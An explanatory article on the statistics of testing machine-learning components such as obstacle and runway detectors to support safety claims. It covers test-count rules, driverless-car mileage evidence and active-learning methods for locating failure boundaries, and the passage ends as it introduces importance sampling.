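# Choosing Training and Test Data to Support a Safety Claim

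## What does a safety claim need from data that average accuracy does not?

A safety claim states that a system meets a given constraint under given conditions, with a given confidence. For example, "On dry city streets this braking system misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand, with 95% confidence." Engineers have long had to defend such claims for aircraft and power stations, and developers of machine-learning systems must now do the same when a learned component steers a car or detects runways. Nobody can read a trained neural network the way an inspector reads a design drawing, so most claims about its behaviour rest on its training and test data.

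Developers usually summarize a model's test results by its average accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right in data they set aside for testing. This is a fair guide to which of two models will make fewer mistakes on similar data, but it doesn't show in which situations the mistakes occur. A safety claim is usually about particular situations, such as when a car is close to a pedestrian.

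The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, traces the difference to where safety engineers and machine-learning developers start. In his account, traditional safety engineers start with an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. They list the scenarios that could arise there, the harms that could follow and the risk that society will accept (for a self-driving lorry on a freeway, he gives one death in 100 million hours), then design and test against that list. Machine-learning developers more often start with whatever data they can gather, much of it collected for another purpose, so nothing ensures that the data cover the domain. The guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If real use is concentrated in a region that the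 data cover poorly, the error there can be arbitrarily large. A US National Academies report examines the same gap between the two disciplines.

Two definitions help to say exactly what an average leaves out. The operating distribution is how often each condition or input occurs in real use. The failure boundary is the set of conditions at which the system passes from meeting the constraint to violating it. Let x stand for one set of conditions (speed, light, distance to the obstacle), and let g(x) be a score that is positive when the system meets the constraint and zero or negative when it fails. Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning*, take this notation from reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that computes how likely structures are to fail. The failure boundary is the set of points where g(x) = 0. The failure probability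 is the chance that g(X) ≤ 0 when X comes from the operating distribution:

P(failure) = E[1{g(X) ≤ 0}]

where the term in brackets is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

A system's failure probability depends on both its failure boundary and its operating distribution, which describes how often it meets different conditions in use. A car with unchanged software keeps its failure boundary when it moves to another city, but its failure probability can change a great deal. Crash rates for human drivers suggest how large the change can be. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States and found that vehicles in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as vehicles in Boston. The risk on weekend nights was 6.2 times that of weekday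 daytime. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a specified operating distribution.

### Three kinds of claim

Safety claims come in at least three kinds, and each calls for different data.

A region claim states that the system never fails within a stated set of conditions: "the detector misses no obstacle inside stopping distance, in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h." How often those conditions arise is irrelevant. Lämmle and colleagues, who study whether a model's error stays within a tolerance, therefore give every part of the input space equal importance and distinguish a model that is valid everywhere from one that is valid on average. In their example, a model's error stays within the tolerance for 80% of inputs but exceeds it across whole stretches of the input space.

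One failure refutes a region claim, but no finite number of passes proves it without an assumption about how fast the system's behaviour can change between tested points. Suppose that the score g can fall by at most L for each unit of distance between conditions. Then a test that passes with a score of m rules out failure within a distance m/L of the tested point, so tests have to be closer together where scores are low. The number of tests needed also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten settings for each of six conditions make a million combinations. For a large neural network, the tester seldom knows a useful value of L. Dietterich suggests a similar check as a thesis proposal. The tester searches between two neighbouring training examples for the point where the network's output departs furthest from a straight line, and collects the next example there if the departure is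 large.

A probability claim states that the failure probability is below a bound, for example that the detector misses fewer than one in a thousand of the obstacles that come inside stopping distance in service. The claim can be true despite a few failures, if they are rare enough. Supporting it requires a great many test cases, either in the proportions of real use or from another distribution whose relation to real use the tester knows well enough to correct for (importance sampling).

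A margin claim states that normal use stays at least a given distance from the failure boundary, such as "in ordinary traffic the detector registers every obstacle at least 10 metres before the car reaches stopping distance." Pass-or-fail results are poor evidence for such a claim. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, a detector that first registers a pedestrian at 55 metres and one that does so at 41 metres both pass, but only the first could lose several metres of range to rain or a dirty lens and still pass. The tester has to find the boundary and measure how close normal use comes to it.

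Even a measured distance can mislead. Dietterich imagines a car that must keep 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, and the car's log shows that it kept its 2 metres, but only because the pedestrian moved. To tell who kept the distance, a tester has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still, and an ordinary log does not contain that information.

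Average accuracy does not directly support any of these claims. It comes closest to supporting the probability claim, because one minus the accuracy estimates the failure probability if the test set follows the operating distribution and every error violates the constraint. Both conditions are often false, and in the following example not every error violates the constraint.

### An obstacle detector

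A camera system must detect obstacles in a car's path. Its developers test two models, A and B, on the same 10,000 images. In 100 of the images, an obstacle is just inside the car's stopping distance, which is how far the car travels between the decision to brake and coming to a stop. In those cases the car must brake immediately, because any delay increases the speed of impact.

| Model | Errors on the 100 near-obstacle images | Errors on the other 9,900 images | Accuracy |
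|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| B | 0 | 50 | 99.5% |

A is more accurate than B, with a fifth of its errors, but A is by far the worse model for the claim "does not miss obstacles inside stopping distance" because it missed one near obstacle in ten. The 100 near-obstacle images make up only 1% of the test set, so a model that missed all of them and got everything else right would still score 99.0%.

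The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A missed the near obstacle in ten images where B detected it, and B missed none that A detected. If the two models were equally prone to miss near obstacles, each of those ten images would have been as likely to be missed by B alone as by A alone, and the probability that the same model would miss all ten is 2 in 1,024.

B may not be the safer model overall. Its fifty errors could be false alarms, in which case the car brakes hard on an empty road and the driver behind may hit it. They could also be obstacles that B missed at long range, which the car has more chances to detect as it approaches. The test supports B on only one claim, so someone has to state the other claims and check the fifty errors against them.

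B's support for that one claim is not very strong either. If B's true miss rate on near obstacles is q, the chance of no misses in 100 independent near-obstacle images is (1 − q)^100, which equals 0.05 when q = 2.95%. So the 100 passes rule out miss rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A detector that misses one near obstacle in fifty would pass the same test 13% of the time.

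The choice of denominator can make this evidence look better than it is. Finding no missed near obstacles puts the miss rate below 3% of the images that contain a near obstacle, but below 0.03% of all 10,000 images. Both figures describe the same result, because only 1% of the images contain a near obstacle. Readers should check which denominator such a figure uses.

The calculation is also valid only if the 100 images are a random, independent sample of the near obstacles the car will meet. If they all came from one sunny afternoon, the 3% bound holds only for sunny afternoons. If they are successive frames of a single video, they are much closer to one test than to 100.

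### The arithmetic of random testing

Random testing, also called plain Monte Carlo, means testing on inputs drawn directly from the operating distribution. Two rules of thumb give the number of tests it needs.

The 3/p rule gives the number of failure-free cases that will show a failure probability below p. If the true rate were p, the chance of n passes in a row would be (1 − p)^n. To claim a rate below p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, so

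n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

According to the formula, a tester needs 2,995 near-obstacle images without a single miss to show that B's miss rate on near obstacles is below 0.1%. Only one image in a hundred shows a near obstacle, so a tester who draws images at random has to collect about 300,000 to get that many. A tester who deliberately collects images of near obstacles, in the same mix the car encounters, still needs 2,995 but doesn't have to collect the rest.

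The rule assumes that the test produces no misses. If the plan allows for one miss, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or about 4,740 near-obstacle images. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem for self-driving cars, in which assessors start with some confidence that the design meets its engineering goal. The paper derives how many more fatality-free miles a fleet needs after a first death to support the original claim again, which depends partly on that prior confidence.

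The 100/p rule applies when a tester wants to estimate the failure probability p, not just put an upper bound on it as the 3/p rule does. With x failures in n cases, the estimate is x/n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(np) for small p. For this to be 10%, np has to be 100, so the tester needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p cases. For a miss rate of 0.1%, that is 100,000 near-obstacle images, or 10 million random ones. Halving the relative error takes four times as many cases.

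Both rules have p in the denominator, so a safer system needs more testing. For Dietterich's lorry, at one death in 100 million hours, the 3/p rule requires 300 million hours without a death, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by a single vehicle.

The same arithmetic applies to a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling, described by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). After 300,000 training episodes, their typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs some 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more episodes than it was trained on. Estimating its failure probability to within 10% would take 11 million. A developer who tested this agent on 50,000 random episodes would most likely see no falls and might conclude that it never falls.

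### Miles, injuries and deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 rate for American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The results at 95% confidence were as follows.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
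| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The 275 million miles come from the 3/p rule, with p equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In every row, the figure for deaths is about 70 times the one for injuries, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

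*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the Gaussian distribution, which RAND, Mobileye and Volvo use for estimates of this type, is inaccurate when crashes are few.

The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11 billion miles, over which a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths. It matters much more for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers. For a 90% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's Gaussian formula gives about 70 million miles. Drivers with the ordinary American fatality rate would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so 70 million miles without one would be very weak evidence that a fleet is safer than they are.

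Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly enough miles. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had put the total at a little over 220 million. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles correspond to 2.96 expected deaths, just short of the 3 that the rule requires.

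The two figures are close, but that does not mean Waymo has passed the RAND test. The test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, while the RAND benchmark covers every road and vehicle type in the country, including motorcycles. RAND counted people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity. The national death rate has also risen since 2013. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put it at 1.20 per 100 million miles for 2024, which would lower the requirement to about 250 million miles.

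Waymo has driven enough miles to show a difference in injury crashes. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, that means roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. For crashes involving serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, with about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58.

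These are Waymo's own figures, and calculating the human injury rate involves some judgement. Waymo raises that rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, a figure that comes from a federal estimate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

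Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers in the areas where it drives. Fatal crashes are rare, so detecting a difference takes many miles. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculated how many miles a fleet would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference from national human crash rates. A fleet with a tenth of the human crash rate would need 3.5 million miles for injury crashes, 56 million for serious ones and 340 million for fatal ones. A fleet with half the human rate would need 15 million, 240 million and 1.45 billion.

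The same study gives human fatal-crash rates by county, which allow a rough estimate for Waymo's cities. At the local rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the national rate for Austin and Atlanta, human drivers would have been involved in about seven or eight fatal crashes over the miles Waymo has driven. (San Francisco's rate is probably too high for the whole Bay Area, so the true figure may be lower.) With so few expected, Waymo would need a count of about two or fewer to show a rate below the human one at 95% confidence. A fleet with half the human rate would average about four fatal crashes over that distance and would have two or fewer only about a quarter of the time. Showing that Waymo's rate is lower may not take many more miles if its true rate is a small fraction of the human one, but it would take more than a billion more miles if its true rate is half.

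Waymo's results for single cities show that a large percentage reduction can be weak evidence when few crashes were expected. In Atlanta, the company reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The 87% reduction in Atlanta injury crashes of any severity is much better evidence, because human drivers would have had about 55 and Waymo had about 7.

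Waymo also pools these miles across all its software and hardware releases, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. The total therefore describes the fleet's history, and a probability claim about the newest release alone would need a new count of miles, starting from zero. Waymo instead approves each release on other evidence and uses the road record as a later check. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in the place of each human driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Random driving would have taken hundreds of millions of miles to produce a handful of such crashes.

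## Which test should come next when the aim is to find the edge of safe operation?

Random testing does not use earlier results to choose the next test. A tester who has seen a braking system pass at 50 km/h and fail at 60 should try 55 next, because the failure boundary lies between those speeds. Active learning uses earlier results to choose the next test, and an acquisition rule is the formula that scores the candidates. A good rule can locate a boundary with a small fraction of the tests that random sampling needs, but it can also leave a whole region of failures untested. Varying a single condition is enough to show both effects.

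### Bisection and the hidden pocket

If a system passes up to some threshold of a single condition, such as rain intensity, and fails beyond it, the tester can locate the threshold by bisection. The tester scales the condition from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most severe) and starts at 0.5. The next test is at 0.75 if the system passes, or at 0.25 if it fails. Each test halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so after ten tests the interval is 1/1,024 wide.

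Random testing is far slower. After n random tests, the gap between the highest pass and the lowest failure averages about 2/(n + 1), so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 tests. With ten more tests, bisection would narrow the gap to a millionth, which would take about two million random tests.

Bisection assumes that there is only one threshold. Suppose the threshold is at 0.70, but the system also fails between 0.30 and 0.31, perhaps because the wipers change speed there. Bisection tests 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on, approaching 0.70. Because the system passed at 0.5, no later test falls below that value. The tester would locate the threshold to three decimal places but wrongly claim that the system is safe everywhere below it.

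Random tests have no such blind spot. Each has a 1% chance of landing in the pocket, so by the 3/p rule about 300 tests (exactly 299) will hit it at least once with 95% probability. A grid of 100 evenly spaced tests would also find the pocket, but the number of tests in a grid multiplies with each added condition, whereas a random test's chance of hitting a pocket depends only on the share of the space that the pocket fills.

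### Gaussian process surrogates

Bisection also reveals less about the boundary when more than one condition varies. With one condition, the boundary is a point, and a pass and a failure bracket it. With two conditions it is a curve and with three a surface, and it may be in several pieces. A pass and a failure then show only that the boundary crosses the line between them.

In 2005, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues faced this difficulty in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, where they wanted to know which values of seven cosmological parameters were compatible with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Testing one set of values in a simulator took about three minutes, so they fitted a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests not yet run, and used its predictions to choose the next test. Choosing among 2,000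 candidates took 20 seconds.

Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, which is still the usual choice. It treats the unknown score g as a random draw from a family of functions in which similar conditions tend to have similar scores. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity decreases as conditions get further apart. For every untested condition, the Gaussian process gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation.

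The simplest case has a single test. Suppose that before testing, every score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the test returns a score of 2. At another condition, whose score has correlation ρ with the tested one,

predicted mean = 2ρ, standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

Close to the test, where ρ = 0.9, the prediction is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Far away, where ρ = 0.1, it is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.99, hardly different from having no test at all. With many tests, the same calculation takes a matrix form:

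μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of observed scores, K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of tested conditions, and k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tested condition.

The formula for σ does not include the scores y, so for a fixed kernel the standard deviation depends on where the tests were, not on their results. This lets a tester pick a batch of tests to run in parallel, updating σ after each choice without waiting for results, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes. The drawback is that a surprising result does not increase the surrogate's uncertainty about nearby conditions unless the tester refits the kernel.

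### The straddle rule

Level set estimation means finding every condition at which an unknown function exceeds a given threshold. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shipping channel that must be at least 20 metres deep, surveyed with an imprecise sonar. One rough reading is enough where the water is 60 metres deep, so most readings should go where the depth is close to 20 metres. In a safety claim, the function is the score g and the threshold is 0.

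For this task Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle rule, which picks the candidate with the highest value of

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|

where t is the threshold. The first term rewards uncertainty, and the second penalizes distance from the threshold. The factor 1.96 comes from the 95% interval of a normal distribution.

Consider an obstacle detector whose score is the number of metres by which its detection range exceeds the car's stopping distance. The surrogate makes these predictions for three candidate tests:

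| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the predicted side is wrong | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, many tests nearby | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 34% | 0.78 |
| Dusk with light rain, few tests nearby | 4 m | 4 m | 16% | 3.84 |
| Clear noon at low speed, no tests nearby | 20 m | 5 m | 0.003% | −10.2 |

The straddle rule picks dusk with light rain. A rule that chose the most likely misclassification would test at dusk again, where the boundary is already known to within a metre, and one that chose the largest standard deviation would test at clear noon, where the detector almost certainly passes. The negative score for clear noon means that the whole 95% interval, from 10.2 to 29.8 metres, is on the safe side.

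Bryan and colleagues compared the rules on artificial functions with known boundaries. They counted the tests each rule needed before the surrogate put 99% of check points on the correct side of the threshold (95% for the function of four conditions).

| Rule | Two conditions, 99% correct | Four conditions, 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 6,254 |
| Likeliest misclassification | more than 10,000 | 6,121 |
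| Largest standard deviation | 207 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 1,265 |

Choosing the test most likely to be misclassified did worse than choosing at random in the two-condition problem. Once that rule finds one stretch of the boundary, it keeps choosing tests there and leaves the rest unexplored. The straddle rule needed about a sixth as many tests as random choice, but it was not always the best. On a discontinuous function of two conditions, it took 963 tests, while a rule that multiplies the chance of misclassification by the standard deviation took 740. Combining closeness to the boundary with uncertainty seems to matter more than the exact formula.

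### What the theory guarantees

The straddle rule came without a guarantee. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) supplied one for a similar algorithm called LSE. LSE keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's score and labels the candidate safe or unsafe once the interval lies wholly on one side of the threshold. It next tests the unlabelled candidate with the greatest distance between the threshold and the nearer end of its interval. For an interval of μ ± 1.96σ, that distance is exactly the straddle score. Unlike the straddle rule, LSE uses a multiplier large enough for all the intervals to hold at once, and it never lets an interval widen. The guarantee bounds the number of tests LSE needs before every label is correct to within a chosen tolerance, with a chosen probability. Some later variants draw the multiplier at random before each test so that it need not increase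 as tests accumulate.

Mason and colleagues showed that when measurements are noisy, the minimum number of tests any rule needs grows with the inverse square of a condition's distance from the threshold. Distinguishing a depth of 20.1 metres from 20 takes a hundred times as many sonar readings as distinguishing 21 from 20. Their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum when the function is linear in known features. Because the conditions nearest the edge take the most tests to classify, in practice the tester has to state a tolerance and stop once the edge is located to within it.

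These guarantees depend on the surrogate describing the system correctly. The 2013 paper models the score as a draw from a Gaussian process. Mason and colleagues allow the score to depart from the assumed class of functions by a limited amount, but under that weaker assumption, no number of tests can reliably classify conditions very near the threshold.

Such an assumption can hide the pocket between 0.30 and 0.31. In one common kernel, the correlation between two conditions a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Suppose ℓ is 0.2, every score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before testing, and the system passes at 0.25 and 0.36 with a score of 1 each time. From these two passes, the surrogate predicts a score of 1.036 with a standard deviation of 0.053 at 0.305, the middle of the pocket. The straddle score there is 1.96 × 0.053 − 1.036, or −0.93, so the rule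 will not place a test there while any candidate has a positive score.

With ℓ = 0.01, the same two passes would give almost no information about 0.305, and the rule would choose a test there. But it would also have to choose a test in every other stretch of that width, which takes about a hundred tests for one condition and vastly more for several. Like the constant L in a region claim, the length scale is an assumption about how fast the system's behaviour can change. Testers usually estimate it from the tests they have run, and if none of those fell in a pocket, the estimate will not allow for one.

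### Tests that return only pass or fail

The straddle rule also needs a score that varies smoothly, and many systems do not provide one. Betti and colleagues simulated a ball rolling over ground with two hollows. The ball comes to rest in one or the other, so its final position jumps as the launch speed changes, but a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel predicts a gradual change. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. With 250 tests and 200 different starting sets, the straddle rule never reached 0.97. On a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, no Gaussian process method reached 0.95.

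Classifiers did better on both problems. A classifier ignores the size of the score and learns only which side of the boundary each condition is on. Engineers had already tried this on control systems. For instance, nobody knows an aircraft's exact mass and centre of gravity during a flight, but engineers know the ranges and need to find which combinations the controller can handle. *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) used a support vector machine, a classifier that computes a number H(x) for each combination x. The classifier predicts that x is safe if H(x) is positive and unsafe if H(x) is negative. The nearer H(x) is to zero, the nearer x is to the predicted boundary.

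Their acquisition rule, expected model change, looks for the test whose result would alter the classifier most. Let y be the result, +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The push that a new test gives to the classifier is then

1 − y·H(x)

Quindlen and colleagues replace y, which is unknown before the test, with the classifier's prediction. The expression becomes 1 − |H(x)|, which is largest where H(x) is closest to zero, so the rule tests the combination closest to the predicted boundary.

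With that substitution, the rule ranks tests last where the classifier is most confidently wrong, for example in a small pocket of failures surrounded by passes. Those tests would be the most informative, because the true push is 1 + |H(x)| wherever the classifier is wrong.

The rule still beat random sampling in all three of their case studies. The largest was a simulated adaptive controller, which adjusts itself while it runs. Two of its four unknowns were in the equations of motion, and the others were the starting position and the maximum control force. The controlled object had to reach three target ranges at set times. Out of 1.285 million combinations, the researchers simulated 500. They chose the first 50 at random and the rest in batches of ten, with a penalty for picking similar combinations in the same batch. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the classifier mislabelled 5.17% of all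 combinations, compared with 9.16% for random sampling. That is 44% fewer errors, but it still leaves about 66,000 combinations mislabelled.

For a safety claim, it matters which way those labels are wrong. In a simpler case with two unknowns, 1.30% of combinations were unsafe but labelled safe. When Quindlen and colleagues penalized that error five times as heavily in training, its rate fell to zero, but the total error rose from 2.58% to 9.50%. They could confirm the zero only because the example was small enough to check all 36,400 combinations. In a real application, they would have had to rely on a random validation sample. Their sample of 250 combinations also showed no such errors, but by the 3/p rule that rules out only rates above about 1.2%. They recommend raising the penalty after sampling has finished, because a shifted boundary would put later tests in the wrong place.

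Quindlen and colleagues also found that cross-validation, a standard check, gave misleading error estimates under active learning. Cross-validation holds back part of the training data, fits the classifier to the rest and counts its errors on the part held back. This estimate rose as tests accumulated, although the true error was falling, because the tests were concentrated around the boundary, where any classifier makes most of its mistakes. They had to draw a separate random sample to measure the error. Tests chosen to find a boundary are a poor sample for judging how accurately it has been found, and a formal guarantee, such as one for a calibrated reachable set (a region meant to contain the system's future states), has to account for how the tests were chosen.

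Nine years later, Betti and colleagues tested the plain version of the rule, without the penalty on similar tests, on increasingly wavy boundaries. Besides the F1 score, they used the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either the true or the predicted boundary to the nearest point on the other. On a wavy boundary, always testing nearest the predicted boundary gave a worse Hausdorff distance than random sampling, because it missed entire stretches. F1 scores often hid the difference, much as average accuracy hides missed obstacles. On the waviest boundary, though, random sampling did better on both measures early on.

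Their own method moves along the predicted boundary and spreads its tests out, which solved most of the problem when the boundary was in one piece. On the genetic switch, it was the only method to reach an F1 score of 0.99 on more than a negligible share of the starting sets. But they concede there is no obvious reason it would find a separate region that the initial tests missed.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

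One way to deal with separate regions is to reserve part of the testing budget for finding them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* by using three acquisition rules side by side. They applied the method to a runway detector for Xwing, which was developing a pilotless cargo aircraft. The detector is a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during landing, and it fails when it misses a runway.

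The researchers used images from a flight simulator and varied the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). They assumed an operating distribution p(x) in which the angle has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and shorter distances are more likely.

In each round, the method first fits a Gaussian process to all the passes and failures so far. A logistic curve turns the output into a predicted chance of failure f(x), and the predicted boundary is where f(x) = 0.5. The method then picks three tests, one with each rule.

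Uncertainty exploration picks the condition with the highest value of

σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt)

where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. The exponent makes common conditions count for more at the start and gradually removes the preference. With α = 1, a condition that is a hundredth as common as another gets a hundredth of the weight in the first round, 63% in the tenth and 95% in the hundredth.

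Boundary refinement picks the condition with the highest value of

[f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt)

The product f(1 − f), where f is the predicted chance of failure, is 0.25 on the predicted boundary and falls to 0.09 where f is 90%, so the tests chosen by this rule stay close to the edge.

Failure-region sampling draws a condition at random from the predicted failure region. More likely conditions are drawn more often, so the tests concentrate on the failures that matter most in service. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the rule samples in proportion to the predicted chance of failure plus a small allowance for uncertainty.

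The researchers run the three tests, add the results and begin the next round. After 333 rounds they had 999 tests, of which 571 were failures. That 57% is a product of the search, not an estimate of how often the detector fails in service. For the estimate, they laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two conditions and added up the probability of the points that the surrogate labels as failures:

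P(failure) ≈ Σ p(x)·1{f(x) ≥ 0.5} / Σ p(x)

This is a form of importance sampling, with the surrogate standing in for the detector. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or about one failure in 170 tests. At that rate, 999 random tests would have produced only about 6 failures, and the resulting estimate would have had a relative standard error of about 40%. By the 100/p rule, reducing that error to 10% would take about 17,000 random tests.

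Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the experiment cannot show that 0.0058 is correct. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but it would also have settled if the surrogate had missed a failure region. The evidence for accuracy comes from artificial problems with known answers. On one that the researchers shaped to resemble the detector's failure region, the three rules together gave a relative error of 0.7% after 999 tests. Four methods that spread tests over the space without using earlier results gave errors of 26% to 58% with the same surrogate. With each of these methods, the surrogate labelled more than 99% of the space correctly, but the part it mislabelled had enough probability under the operating distribution to distort the estimate.

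### The ablation

Moss and colleagues ran the method with some of the rules switched off to see what each rule contributes. The test problem had two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 tests, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Rules in use | Relative error of the failure probability | Share of tests that were failures | Share of the space labelled correctly |
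|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement only | 93.7% | 41% | 96.0% |
| Failure-region sampling only | 21.7% | 71% | 96.0% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone had a relative error of 94%. It tends to find one failure region, trace its outline carefully and miss the other, much as bisection converges on 0.70 and misses the pocket at 0.30. Its surrogate still labelled 96% of the space correctly, less than two percentage points below the full method.

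Five runs are too few to separate the full method's error of 3.6% from the 4.4% of exploration alone, and combining exploration with boundary refinement gave a worse error of 18.5%. So the ablation is strong evidence against refining the boundary without exploring, but weak evidence that refinement improves the probability estimate. The full method's clearer advantage is that it found about seven times as many failures as exploration alone, and more likely ones, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Developers need those examples to fix the detector.

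This was also a fairly easy search. In a companion experiment, about 5% of tests spread uniformly over the same space were failures, so the two squares fill roughly 5% of it. The full method uses 30 of its 90 tests for exploration. Thirty random tests would have a 79% chance of hitting a region that fills 5% of the space, but only a 26% chance of hitting one that fills 1%. Exploration by standard deviation should do somewhat better, because it spreads its tests more evenly than chance does. Even so, a tester who is worried about small failure regions has to base the number of exploration tests on the smallest region that would invalidate the claim. For a region that fills 1% of the space, that means about 300 random tests in addition to those that refine the boundary.

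### From two conditions to a certificate

The runway study varied only two conditions. Moss and colleagues suggest adding others, such as roll angle, time of day, weather and the choice of airport. But a grid with 500 points per condition has 125 million points for three conditions and about 16 quadrillion for six. They acknowledge that the grid may not scale and point to sampling methods that could replace it. The surrogate would still have to be accurate across a much larger space, where 999 tests would lie much further apart.

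The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed operating distribution. With a standard deviation of half a degree, approaches steeper than 5 degrees are more than four standard deviations above the average and make up about 3 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation were three quarters of a degree, these approaches would be about 120 times as common, and any failures among them would count about 120 times as much in the estimate. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights. They also propose flying a selection of the safe test conditions to check that the simulator's images give the same results as real ones.

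In 2023 they reported that the method was supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification process for the cargo aircraft, alongside the established procedures for airborne software. Joby Aviation, a maker of electric air taxis, has since bought Xwing's autonomy division, according to FLYING's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing*. The flight software, now called Superpilot, flies modified Cessna Caravans. Joby's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) reports that it has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours.

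AviationNews.eu's *Joby Aviation Launches Landmark U.S. Tour as FAA Certification Nears* reports that a federal pilot programme allows Joby to start early operations, some with Superpilot, in 11 states before formal type certification. In a post quoted in Urban Air Mobility News' *Joby reports first flight of the latest version of its Superpilot™*, the company called the newest version "a significant step toward routine uncrewed operations". This does not amount to certification for such operations, and there is no public sign that the FAA has accepted a failure probability estimated from a surrogate.

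## How can rare failures be counted without waiting for them?

Moss and colleagues estimated the runway detector's failure probability from a surrogate model, so any error in the surrogate carried over into the estimate. Importance sampling more often uses a model only to choose test cases, and counts only results from the system itself. The tester draws cases from a proposal distribution, in which failures are more common than in service, and then weights each failure to correct for the biased sampling.

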